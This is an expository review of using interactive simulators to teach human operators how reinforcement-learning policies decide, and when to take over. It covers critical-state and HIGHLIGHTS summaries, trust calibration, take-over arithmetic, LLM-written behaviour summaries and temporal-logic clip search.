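# Using interactive simulation to teach operators how a reinforcement-learning policy makes decisions

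## What the operator has to learn and what a simulator can show

Operator training by interactive simulation prepares people to supervise a machine that learned its behaviour through reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error machine learning, rather than following hand-written rules. The operator might be a driver in an automated car or an engineer in charge of robot arms in a factory. Before the machine is deployed, operators watch it in a simulator, question it, predict its next move and practise stepping in. It is still unsettled whether this training gives them an accurate picture of the machine or mostly makes them more confident in it. Most of the controlled studies tested members of the public on small games, grid worlds and simple driving simulators, so applying the findings to professionals is an extrapolation.

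### What a learned policy is

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent makes a long series of decisions. At each step it receives a description of its situation, the state, and takes an action. Its surroundings then change to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. For example, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) used a simulated highway in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*. The state lists the car's lane, position and heading, and the relative positions, headings and speeds of nearby cars. The action is a change in steering angle. The reward goes up with forward progress and down when the car gets close to other traffic, strays from the centre of its lane or steers sharply.

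The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, the discount is 0.99 per step, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Training therefore favours the quicker route to the same reward.

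Many methods also estimate Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward to expect if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = the average of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here s is the present state, a the action, r₁, r₂ and so on the rewards that follow, and γ the discount. A simple agent calculates the Q-value of every available action and takes the action with the highest value. The Q-values therefore show which action the agent ranks first and by how much. But Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* that the numbers alone give no insight into the drawbacks and benefits behind the ranking. If staying in lane scores 8 and overtaking scores 5 (invented figures), the gap might come from the risk of a collision, the penalty for steering, or a bad estimate.

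An engineer could print the whole policy for a tiny problem as a table and read it. Larger problems need a neural network, whose program code is little help because it only specifies how to multiply and add. The network's behaviour depends on the numerical weights that training produced. There are often a great many weights, and no single one corresponds to a rule such as "brake for pedestrians". Huang and colleagues describe networks that turn raw camera images directly into probabilities over actions, and nobody can check what such a policy would do in every possible state.

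Researchers have tried to get round this by making the policy itself readable. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers and separates policies that are readable by design, such as decision trees, from readable surrogates built afterwards to imitate an opaque policy. An operator can learn about the original policy from a surrogate only as far as the imitation is accurate. A simulator can instead run the original network from a given state and record what it does. But each recorded run, or rollout, follows a single path, so the operator has to generalise from a few rollouts to all other situations.

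### Training the policy and training the operator

Simulators are used both to train the policy and to teach the operator. During policy training, the simulator generates large amounts of experience, and each reward is used to update the policy's weights, without anyone needing to watch. The weights stay fixed while the operator learns.

The same simulator can be used to train an agent and to show people how it behaves. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, trained a driving agent in the Highway-Env simulator, collected episodes of its driving and showed a few of them to people. But a person cannot watch as much driving as a learning algorithm trains on. In the paper's pilot study, participants found even a summary of seven episodes too long.

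A simulator can still save the operator time. Huang and colleagues note that people come to understand a robot better just by being around it, but that this may take a while. They hope that more informative examples will speed it up. A simulator can put the car behind a braking lorry forty times in a morning, rewind, change one detail and let the car crash without hurting anyone. However, if the policy was trained in the same simulator, the operator only sees how it behaves in its training environment.

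### Two decisions and their arithmetic

Huang and colleagues split the operator's task into deciding whether to deploy the policy and deciding when to take control from it once it is running. If the policy performs badly enough in the simulator, the operator rejects it before deployment. If it passes, the operator must decide at every moment of use whether to take over.

Menkes and colleagues formalize the take-over decision by adding four things to the usual description of a reinforcement-learning problem: the agent's policy, the human's policy, a take-over cost c and a take-over length h. At each step the human sees the current state and may suspend the agent, which incurs the cost c and gives the human's policy control for h steps. Both policies are fixed, so neither the agent nor the human improves at the task. The human's policy is not necessarily better in every state, because people,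 like agents, see only part of a situation and misjudge hard problems.

If all these quantities are known, the best rule for taking over can be calculated. But Menkes and colleagues say the operator usually does not know the agent's policy. An operator who cannot predict what the agent will do may intervene too rarely, letting a poor or dangerous policy continue, or so often that the agent is of little use.

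The researchers also supply a test case, which will serve as the running example. A car on a four-lane highway follows an extensively trained policy in three of the lanes. In the leftmost lane, it follows a degenerate policy that relies on a single action, either accelerating or slowing down. Real policies seldom fail within such clear boundaries, but the researchers built this flaw in on purpose, so they knew exactly where a human should step in.

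As an invented example of the decision to take over, suppose that an error by the policy causes a loss of 10, a take-over causes a loss of 1, and the operator makes no mistakes once in control. If the chance of an error on the next stretch of road is 0.2, leaving the policy in control has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so taking over is better. If the chance is 0.05, the expected loss is only 0.5, so leaving the policy in control is better. The break-even chance of an error is the loss from a take-over divided by the loss from an error, here 0.1.

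An operator who can also make mistakes has less reason to take over. Even where the policy fails one time in five, an operator with a 0.12 chance of making the same error reduces the risk by only 0.08. The resulting benefit of 0.8 is too small to justify taking over. A longer take-over (larger h) lowers the threshold for stepping in. If one take-over covers three risky stretches instead of one, a flawless operator is justified in taking over once the probability of failure exceeds about 0.03 per stretch. But a long take-over can also continue into road that the policy would have handled better.

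The highway example again uses invented numbers and assumes a flawless operator. The chance of an error per stretch is 0.05 in each of the three good lanes and 0.2 in the leftmost lane. The car spends equal time in all four lanes, and a take-over lasts one stretch.

| When the operator takes over | Average cost per stretch |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.875 |
| Always | 1.000 |
| Only in the leftmost lane | 0.625 |
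| Only in the rightmost lane | 1.000 |

Per stretch, an operator who knows the right lane does 0.25 better than one who never touches the wheel, while an operator who is confident about the wrong lane does 0.125 worse. A mistaken understanding of the policy can therefore be worse than none.

In control engineering, *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) makes a similar comparison between the expected future costs of machine and human control, and includes the cost of switching. In its model, the threshold for a human override is a cost term divided by the person's propensity to override, so a more attentive person takes over for a smaller advantage. A training course that only made operators quicker to intervene would therefore lower the threshold in all four lanes, including the three that do not need it.

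### Why an average is not enough

The 0.2 and the 0.05 do not appear on any dashboard. Huang and colleagues observe that people meeting a robot usually hear only summary statistics, such as that a self-driving car has covered more than a million miles without causing an accident. In one of their experiments, on the video game Pong, the comparison group learned only that the policy "wins in 95% of cases". Such a policy might lose one game in twenty at random, or it might lose every game in which the ball comes in steeply from above. A supervisor could do something about the second pattern.

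On the invented highway, the average chance of an error is 0.0875, just under break-even. An operator who knows only this figure never takes over, which is the wrong choice whenever the car is in the leftmost lane. The average also depends on how often each situation occurs. If heavy traffic pushes the car into the leftmost lane half the time, the average rises to 0.125 even though the policy has not changed, and the same operator would take over everywhere.

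Policies with similar average failure rates can fail in different situations. Huang and colleagues trained two driving policies that crashed about once per 700 and once per 640 time steps, yet the second failed in a few simple traffic situations that the first had learned to handle. An average helps an operator decide whether to deploy a policy, but it is nearly useless for deciding when to take over, unless failures occur at random.

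### Mental models and trust

The operator needs a mental model, a working picture of what the policy will do and where it fails. Anderson and colleagues describe a mental model as, roughly, a person's understanding of how the agent works. They say a good one lets the person make sense of the agent's behaviour, and a very good one lets them predict it. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, adds that a good mental model helps the user mentally simulate the system and understand its limits. These limits matter most to a supervisor. Menkes and colleagues give the example of a car that wanders between lanes on an open road with nobody near it. Predicting this imperfect driving would hardly help anyone decide when to take over.

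Operators also start with their own ideas about how an agent will behave. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports on people who worked with a reinforcement-learning agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. They had played the game for 50 to 100 hours and were used to commercial game opponents, which designers tune to behave as players expect. Their mental models of the new agent were "impressively wrong and surprisingly persistent". Many explained its behaviour as though it were a person, and several called it terrible and were reluctant to use it. Stark contrasts between good and bad behaviour, explained consistently in the language of the game, helped to correct these mental models.

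Even a correct mental model may not improve the operator's work. Menkes and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which human-AI teams did better once the user accurately understood the AI's errors. They also cite others in which explaining the AI's recommendations did not always help.

Trust differs from a mental model, though it partly depends on one. *Trust in automation*, a widely used 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. An operator can trust a system and still not use it, for instance because there is no time to switch it on.

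An operator's trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the policy is in each situation. Overtrust means expecting the policy to cope where it does not, and it leads to over-reliance, in which the operator fails to take over. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a faulty automated navigation system carry the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, means expecting the policy to fail in situations it can handle. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes drivers who would keep hold of the wheel even though the automation could drive more safely and efficiently.

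Lee and See define resolution as the degree to which a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. On the highway, someone who trusts the car equally in all four lanes may have the right amount of trust on average but has no resolution, and so no reason to take over in one lane rather than another. Keeping trust calibrated also requires an accurate, continually updated view of how reliable the system is, according to *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026).

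European law will soon require some of this. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, stay alert to over-reliance, and override or stop it. According to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

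### Four ways to use the simulator

Operators have to do much of this learning in advance. Menkes and colleagues doubt that it is realistic to explain each state in real time and expect the user to decide at once whether to intervene. A simulator offers four ways to learn beforehand.

Watching clips demands the least of the operator. Someone runs the policy many times and picks a few rollouts or single states, called a policy summary, to convey how it behaves overall. What the operator learns depends on which ones are picked. After a minute of driving in which the car never enters the leftmost lane, the operator would think well of the policy and not know about its flaw.

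Questioning the policy gives the operator more control. The operator might pause a scene, move the car one lane to the left and run it again, or ask what would have happened if the car had braked. These are counterfactuals, meaning what the policy would do, or what would happen next, if the state or the action were different. But an operator who doesn't suspect that lanes matter may never think to move the car.

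In a third exercise, the operator predicts the agent's next action. In the study by Anderson and colleagues, participants looked at a game position, said which object the agent would attack and why, and then saw its move. A wrong guess shows learners that their mental model is wrong somewhere, which is easy to miss when just watching.

In supervision practice, the policy drives, the operator decides when to take over, and the simulator penalises every error and every take-over. On the invented highway, an operator who takes over only in the leftmost lane would receive an average penalty of 62.5 across a hundred stretches, compared with 87.5 for one who never takes over.

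## Choosing which situations to show

An operator can watch only a few clips of a policy, so someone has to choose them. The easiest methods are to play a recording from the start until the operator runs out of time, or to cut clips from it at random. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, object that much of a long recording, such as an hour in a traffic jam, doesn't interest viewers. People may give up or stop paying attention before anything important happens.

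Random clips are quicker to watch, but they mostly show whatever the policy does most often. Suppose the car on the highway now spends only 2% of its time in the leftmost lane, where its policy is faulty. Five randomly chosen moments will all fall outside that lane about 90% of the time (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90), and fifty will do so more than a third of the time. The person preparing the clips therefore needs a rule for finding rare but important situations.

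### Critical states

Huang and colleagues observe that the choice of action hardly matters in most states, such as driving on an empty highway. They call a state critical when the action matters much more than usual, such as when the car in front brakes hard and the car behind has to slow down at once. They offer two rules for finding critical states.

The entropy rule uses the policy's probabilities over actions. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices, and a state counts as critical if its entropy is below a threshold t:

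H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s) < t

Here π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. A policy that gives each of three actions a probability of one third has an entropy of 1.10, using natural logarithms. If it gives one action 0.98 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy drops to 0.11. Selecting states with entropy below 0.5 would include only the second case, where the policy almost always takes the same action.

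The entropy rule is useless for a policy that puts all its probability on one action in each state, because it marks every state as critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their policies with Soft Actor-Critic, which adds an entropy bonus to the reward. The bonus encourages the policy to act randomly where the choice of action has little effect on the return and to commit to an action where the effect is large.

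The value rule uses Q-values instead. A state counts as critical if the best action is worth much more than the average action:

max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a) > t

The difference between the highest Q-value and the average is the estimated loss from picking an action at random instead of the best one. With Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 9.8, the average is 9.9 and the difference is 0.1, so a random choice would do almost no harm. With Q-values of 10, −5 and −20, the average is −5 and the difference is 15. Steering is continuous in the researchers' driving simulator, so they divided it into 200 possible actions to calculate the average.

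Huang and colleagues found the value rule more reliable in practice, because a policy can get the entropy bonus by exploiting quirks of the simulator. For example, if the simulator caps steering commands at a limit, the policy can spread its probabilities over many commands beyond that limit, which all have the same effect.

Both rules rely on the policy's own numbers, which may be wrong. Suppose a policy has never learned that driving through a red light is dangerous. It might estimate the value of braking at 10 and of driving on at 9.9, when driving on is really worth −50. The estimate for braking is only 0.05 above the average, so the red light does not count as critical and never appears in a clip. Huang and colleagues call this a false negative. In a false positive, the policy treats an ordinary state as critical, for instance by strongly favoring slowing down when the car ahead is still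 far away. A policy can also take the wrong action in a state that is critical.

The researchers expect operators to spot these errors because operators know the task. A driver who sees no red lights among the clips should reject the car, or at least take over at every red light. If a clip showed the car handling a critical situation well, the driver should leave the car in control when that situation comes up on the road.

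However, a missing clip is only weak evidence because of how Huang and colleagues shorten the list. They record 10,000 time steps of the policy and keep the most critical 10%. An algorithm then sorts these 1,000 states into ten clusters, and the operator sees the most critical state from each. The algorithm groups states by the activity they produce in the network's last hidden layer, so two scenes may share a cluster even if they look different to a person. If the ten clips include no red light, the operator cannot tell whether the policy ignores red lights or the red lights shared a cluster with a more critical scene.

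### What people learned from critical states

Huang and colleagues first tested how people react to each type of error. They divided 72 online participants into six groups and introduced them to a policy for Pong. Five groups saw sets of critical states that the researchers assembled by hand, with at most one error per set. The sixth group learned only how often the policy won. Everyone then looked at six positions and said whether they would take control in each.

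Compared with people whose clips showed only correct play, those who saw a wrong action trusted the policy less, were less willing to deploy it and were more likely to think it needed help. For each rating, the probability of a difference at least this large would be below 0.0001 if the clips had no effect.

False positives and missing critical states did not reliably lower the ratings. People in these groups tended to take control more often in the two positions that mattered, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11). Huang and colleagues suggest that participants gave the policy the benefit of the doubt because Pong is so simple. With about twelve people per group, the study could also have been too small to detect a moderate effect. Still, the result is worrying for supervision, since operators can discover a missing critical state only by noticing its absence.

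Almost half of the people who had watched clips of the policy playing correctly in similar positions still took control unnecessarily.

The second experiment used the two trained driving policies with similar crash rates. The better one had trained for 10,000 iterations and the worse one for 3,000. Sixty participants saw both policies. One group watched ten critical states from each, another watched a one-minute rollout of each, and a third watched each policy act in random states. All participants then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine traffic scenes, seven of them critical.

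Only people who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take over from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001), which is the result an operator trainer would want. They also tended to report more trust in the better policy, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Viewers of critical states were also less willing than the other two groups to take over from either policy. This may be an improvement with the better policy, but it is more troubling with the worse one, which was known to fail in at least two of the seven critical scenes. Participants were not penalized for crashes or needless take-overs, so the experiment does not show whether their reluctance to take over would have made the driving safer.

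Huang and colleagues leave open what to do about a policy that performs well in the simulator but has critical states that make no sense. They suspect that people should not trust it, because it will probably fail in situations outside its training.

### HIGHLIGHTS

Amir and Amir published a similar approach in the same year. Their algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, measures the importance of a state as the difference between the best and worst Q-values:

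I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

This usually ranks states in much the same order as the value rule, but the two rankings can differ when there are many actions. The following examples use invented Q-values.

| Q-values in the state | Best minus average | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 9.9, 9.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10, −5, −20 | 15 | 30 |
| 199 actions at 10, one at −20 | 0.15 | 30 |

In the last row, HIGHLIGHTS rates the state as very important even though almost any action would do. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure may not make sense when there are many possible actions, because an agent would never consider the worst one. They tested it on a version of Pac-Man, where the player has at most four moves.

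In tests, the agent played 50 games while HIGHLIGHTS calculated the importance of each state. The algorithm kept five clips and replaced the least important one whenever a more important state came up. Each clip covered 40 consecutive states, including ten after the important one, so that viewers could see what led up to the decision and what followed. A minimum gap between clips kept them from overlapping.

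The five most important states may still be very similar. In HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant, a new state can replace only the most similar state already in the summary, and only if the new one is more important. A moderately important state can therefore stay in the summary if nothing else there resembles it.

Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man agents for different lengths of time, and their average scores ranged from 2,262 to 3,826. In the first experiment, 40 people watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, with a small bonus for picking the better player. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS summaries than with the opening clips of a recording, and 2.4 times higher than with random clips.

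The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst. Judging by the participants' comments, the best agent may have seemed reckless because it took more risks early in the game. An operator who has time to watch only the start of a run could likewise reject a policy for behavior that helps it later.

A second experiment with 48 people tested HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The variant helped most with the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents. There, the odds of a correct choice were about four times as high as with the basic algorithm. Participants often explained that they had seen the weakest agent get caught by a ghost.

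In one of the comparisons, though, participants chose much more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary may think it is sufficient because they don't know what it left out. Operators who have watched five clips could easily make the same mistake.

Another problem is that poorly trained agents have less accurate Q-values, so the algorithm may miss situations that people would consider important. Participants in the first experiment clearly preferred HIGHLIGHTS summaries only when the clips came from the best agent. Amir and Amir suggest that this could be because the weaker agents' Q-values were less accurate or because those agents had few skills to show. If inaccurate Q-values are the reason, the policies that most need supervision will also produce the least useful summaries.

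Later work also suggests that the choice of states matters. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) adapted HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to Pac-Man agents that use deep neural networks. People who watched its summaries were better at comparing agents and describing their strategies than people who watched situations the agents were likely to meet often. The researchers also added saliency maps, which colour the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent's decision, but in most cases these did not significantly improve participants' performance.

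### How viewers generalise from a clip

Clips are useful only if operators can use them to predict what the policy will do in situations the clips did not show. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz et al., 2019) compares two ways a viewer might do this. In imitation learning, the viewer looks for a similar situation and expects the same action. In inverse reinforcement learning, the viewer infers the agent's goal and predicts the action that would best achieve it. A computer can simulate either kind of viewer and choose the examples from which that viewer would learn the most.

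Lage and colleagues first ran simulations on a navigation grid, a small Pac-Man game and a model of HIV treatment. Simulated viewers usually predicted actions best when they learned by the method the researchers had assumed when choosing the examples. On the grid questions that the researchers later gave to people, simulated viewers predicted 78% to 100% of actions correctly from matching examples, but only 11% to 22% from mismatched ones.

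The researchers then asked 147 people to study a summary and predict an agent's action in nine new states. In the HIV task, which disguised the medical names, 78% of participants described some form of imitation. People predicted 45% of actions correctly from examples chosen for imitation learners and 33% from examples chosen for inverse reinforcement learning. Random guessing would have been correct 25% of the time.

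On the grid, the choice of summary made no significant difference. Participants scored 38% and 37%, compared with 20% for guessing. Those who said they had inferred the agent's goal predicted 66% of actions correctly, while those who described imitation predicted 27%. But these groups contained just 20 and 11 people. They had also chosen their own methods, so the more capable participants may have been more likely to look for a goal. Some people thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, even though the instructions said that it navigated only by the colour of the tiles.

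An operator who knows the domain might do better than these participants, but good clips don't guarantee good predictions. Each way of generalising could go wrong on the highway. Someone who thinks the car is trying to avoid collisions will expect it to brake behind a lorry in any lane, but a policy that always accelerates in the leftmost lane would hit the lorry there. Someone who relies on imitation could predict this after seeing a clip from that lane, but only if they realised that the lane mattered, rather than, say, the lorry's colour.

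### Scoring summaries for take-over decisions

Menkes and colleagues designed their summaries specifically for people who have to decide when to take over. They propose three scores for comparing sets of recorded episodes and calculate each score on episodes held out of the summary.

The uncertainty score uses two groups of neural networks that estimate Q-values. One group trains on all the recorded episodes, and the other trains only on those in the summary. The score divides the disagreement within the summary group by the disagreement within the full group, and a lower score is better. The researchers expect complex situations to cause more disagreement, so including them in the summary should lower the score.

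The reconstruction score is the mean squared difference between the average estimates of the same two groups. A low score means that the summary leads to much the same Q-values as the full data.

The likelihood score leaves Q-values aside. A classifier learns to predict the agent's actions from the summary alone. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the agent's actual actions in other states:

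score = average of log P(a | s)

A perfect classifier scores 0, and worse predictions lower the score. If the classifier assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 to the two actions actually taken, the score is −0.16. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, it is −1.20. Menkes and colleagues think this score may be closest to how a person would interpret a summary. Like Lage and colleagues' imitation learning, the score assumes that the viewer learns a direct link between situations and actions.

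Scoring every possible summary is impractical because there are more than 75 million ways to choose five episodes from 100. The researchers instead use a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely based on natural selection. It starts by scoring random sets of episodes. In each round, it keeps some of the best sets, makes new ones by mixing episodes from pairs of good sets, and adds some fresh random sets.

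In a pilot study, participants watched a summary of an agent's behaviour and then tried to pick out that agent from others with very different policies. If the summary included a collision, they tended to match it with other scenes that had collisions, regardless of the agents' speeds or lane changes. One dramatic clip may therefore distract an operator from the pattern of behaviour that would have predicted the crash.

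The main experiment tested only the likelihood score, using the car with the built-in fault in the leftmost lane. The 160 participants each saw five episodes with either high or low scores. They then answered ten questions by choosing which of two paused driving scenes they would take over in. People who had seen the high-scoring episodes did better (p = 0.02) and were more likely to recognise that the leftmost lane needed intervention.

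This is direct evidence that the choice of clips can improve take-over decisions, but the test was narrow. Only five of the ten questions had a correct answer and were scored. Participants knew they had to take over in one of two scenes, whereas a real operator must also decide whether to intervene at all. The fault was tied to a single lane, which made it easier to describe than many real faults. The experiment compared a high-scoring summary with a low-scoring one, so it did not show that the likelihood score works better than HIGHLIGHTS or random clips.

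Rare dangers can also have little effect on the likelihood score because it averages over all the recorded states. Suppose again that the car spends 2% of its time in the leftmost lane. With a summary that leaves out that lane, the classifier gives the agent's actual actions a probability of 0.1 there and 0.9 elsewhere, for a score of −0.149. With a summary that includes the lane, the probabilities are 0.9 there and 0.85 elsewhere, for a score of −0.161. The search would therefore select the first summary, even though it doesn't show the fault. Giving more weight to states where a mistake would be serious could correct this.

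### Text instead of video

Viewers of a video have to find patterns in the agent's behaviour themselves. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) used a large language model to describe these patterns in words. They recorded 50 episodes of each agent in small grid worlds and used fixed rules to translate the observations and actions into sentences. From this log, GPT-4 Turbo wrote ten summaries of each agent's behaviour, and the researchers chose one that was neither too general nor too specific.

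Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. On average, the summaries generated by a language model covered 81% of the students' points, with half marks for partial matches. The students then checked the points in the generated summaries that they had not made themselves, and the generated summaries scored 82% for accuracy on the same marking scheme. The errors included a claim that one agent often checked for walls in adjacent squares, which none of the students who assessed that summary agreed with.

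Admoni and colleagues then compared the text with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos in a study of 192 people. About three quarters preferred the text. But when participants had to match a summary to one of three short videos, their accuracy did not differ significantly between text and video for any of the three agents tested. For one agent, which could see only nearby squares, people who read the text were significantly more confident in their answers (p = 0.0008).

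Several participants liked the language model's text because it explained why the agent behaved as it did. However, the model had only a log of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, and no access to its network, so any reasons it gave were guesses based on behaviour. An operator trainer who relied on satisfaction surveys would choose the text and might only make operators more confident.

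Engineers can check some of these statements against recorded behaviour. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) describes a system that lists the conditions under which an agent takes each action and measures how well this list represents the data. Such a check could catch a false claim about the leftmost lane before an operator reads it, but it cannot show whether operators would understand the statements.

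Text still has an advantage when the fault follows a simple rule. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues argue in *From Actions to Words* that selected demonstrations often reveal local behaviour but give limited insight into the overall strategy. An operator can read "The car accelerates in the leftmost lane whatever is ahead" in a few seconds, but might need several clips to work it out. But the sentence doesn't show how quickly the gap to the next car closes. *SySLLM* proposes combining the two formats, using clips to illustrate each pattern in the text. This might also expose invented patterns, since there would be no clips of them.

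Another way to save time is to reduce a recording to a map of its main states. Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues (2024) tried this with Atari games in *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning*. Their participants were as accurate at matching an agent's behaviour with these maps as with full animations, but there were only nine of them, so the pilot study could have missed a sizeable difference.

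### Choosing clips for safe supervision

Most of these experiments measured how well people could recognise an agent, compare it with another or predict its actions. A summary that gives people this general familiarity with an agent may still leave out where its policy fails and how often.

Critical states and HIGHLIGHTS both find moments when a mistake would have serious consequences, even if those moments are rare in the recording. Take-over decisions in Huang and colleagues' driving study also give some support for using critical states. But both methods may miss important situations if the policy has not learned to treat them as important. To address this, Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance ratings of several agents. If red lights are rated critical for other driving policies but not for the one under review, the operator should see how it behaves at red lights.

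*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that situations where an agent is confident may indicate its capabilities, while those where it is indecisive could reveal its limitations. If so, using the entropy rule to pick low-entropy states would mostly show operators what the policy does well. Picking high-entropy states instead would not reliably show its limitations, because a policy trained with an entropy bonus also acts randomly when the choice of action doesn't matter.

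The entropy rule would probably catch the fault in the leftmost lane, but only because the researchers made the policy always take the same action there. This gives the policy zero entropy in that lane, so every state there would count as critical. If the fault instead made the policy hesitate between braking and accelerating, the entropy would be high and the rule would miss it.

The likelihood score has the best direct evidence for use in supervision, because Menkes and colleagues tested it on take-over decisions. It is also meant to help operators predict the policy's actions, which they need to do. Its main drawback is that it favors common situations.

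Another approach is to search for situations that go badly instead of waiting for them to appear in a recording. In *Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières, Cooper and Bannay propose showing a best-case, a worst-case and a most probable scenario. Finding the exact scenarios is computationally hard, so they train a second policy to control the environment. To approximate the worst case, this policy works against the agent. On the highway, it might make other cars brake or cut in at the worst moments, exposing a fault that ordinary traffic would rarely trigger.

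Worst-case clips help find faults, but they could also lead operators to trust the policy too little. Menkes and colleagues' pilot suggests that people give collisions too much weight, and an operator who sees only worst cases may take over in all four lanes. Showing the most probable scenario as well provides some balance.

Evidence also supports mixing selection rules. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, tested video summaries based on different aspects of an agent's history. They found that covering a variety of aspects was crucial for helping people understand the agent's strengths and limitations. For supervision, a mixed set might include critical states, worst cases and some ordinary driving. However, rules that select from recordings cannot show a situation that was never recorded.

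Whatever mix of situations operators see, they also need to know how often each one occurs. Amir and Amir recommend conveying this so that people don't give too much or too little weight to individual events. Supervisors also need the failure rate, because a single crash looks the same whether the policy fails in that situation 5% or 20% of the time. Under the earlier example's assumptions, taking over is worthwhile only at 20%. A clip of a crash should therefore come with a count of how many times the car faced the same situation and how many times it got through safely.

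## Letting the operator question the policy

Operators who watch clips chosen by someone else are often left with questions. If the car on the highway brakes late behind a lorry, the operator may wonder whether the lane, the lorry or the speed was the cause, and the next clip may have nothing to do with any of them. With a simulator, the operator can search recorded rollouts, set up a state and watch what the policy does, or see what would have happened if it had acted differently.

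### What each kind of question can reveal

A search of recorded rollouts shows what the policy did but leaves out states it never visited. Suppose that a lorry brakes hard in front of the car in the leftmost lane in one of every 1,000 episodes. A library of 500 episodes will contain no example about 61% of the time (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). An empty result could therefore mean that the policy avoids the situation, that the simulated traffic seldom produces it, or that the library is too small.

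The operator can test the policy in states it might never reach by itself by setting the state directly. For example, the operator can put the car in the leftmost lane with a lorry 20 metres ahead, start the simulator and see what the policy does. The result doesn't show how often the situation comes up, though. The operator can also build scenes that could never occur, and a neural network outputs an action for those too, with nothing to mark it as meaningless.

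To ask about another action, the operator changes what the car does instead of where it is. If the car accelerated into the lorry, the operator can rewind, force it to brake for one step and then give control back to the policy. If the car now stops in time, a single bad decision caused the crash. If the policy accelerates again and hits the lorry anyway, the problem is how it drives in that lane. The Q-value of braking also estimates the result of braking once and then following the policy, but it is only as good as the policy's training. Forcing the car to brake doesn't show under what conditions the policy would have braked on its own.

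### Searching recordings with ASQ-IT

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a system that finds clips that match a user's description. In pilot studies using the arcade game Frogger, people could at first ask for whatever they liked. Many requests, such as "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log," were too vague for a computer to process. The researchers then tried a written template and finally settled on drop-down menus.

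Before anyone asks a question, engineers run the policy in the simulator and record every frame. Short programs then label each frame with true-or-false facts that a domain expert has chosen. On a simulated highway, these include which lane the car is in and whether it is behind another car. The system works without access to the policy's network or rewards.

The user then fills in menus for the first frame of the clip, the last frame and what happens in between. A menu left blank puts no restriction on the clip. The highway version allows 30,000 different queries. For example, a user can search for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, stops being behind a car at some point, and ends in lane 4.

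The system translates this into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time:

(lane-1 ∧ behind) ∧ F ¬behind ∧ F G lane-4

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The first bracket describes the opening frame. F means "at some point from here on" and G means "always from here on", so F G lane-4 requires the car to reach lane 4 and still be there when the clip ends. If the user wants the car to stay behind another vehicle for the whole journey, the formula becomes:

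(lane-1 ∧ behind) ∧ X(behind U lane-4)

Here X means "from the next frame" and U means "until".

To find matching clips, the system turns the formula into an automaton, a simple program that reads the labels one frame at a time and tracks how much of the pattern has matched so far. The following invented recording illustrates the search for the first formula.

| Frame | Lane | Behind a car |
|---|---|---|
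| 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | No |
| 3 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | Yes |
| 5 | 2 | No |
| 6 | 3 | No |
| 7 | 4 | No |
| 8 | 4 | Yes |

The automaton reads forwards until a matching clip ends, at frame 7. A reversed automaton then reads backwards from frame 7 to a valid beginning at frame 4. The system shows frames 4 to 7 and resumes the search at frame 8. It reads each recording at most twice, so the search time grows in proportion to the length of the recording. In a test of ten queries, the search took an average of 0.19 seconds, less time than making the video took. The system also sets a minimum and a maximum clip length, because a long clip can match the start and end of a query while showing unrelated driving in the middle.

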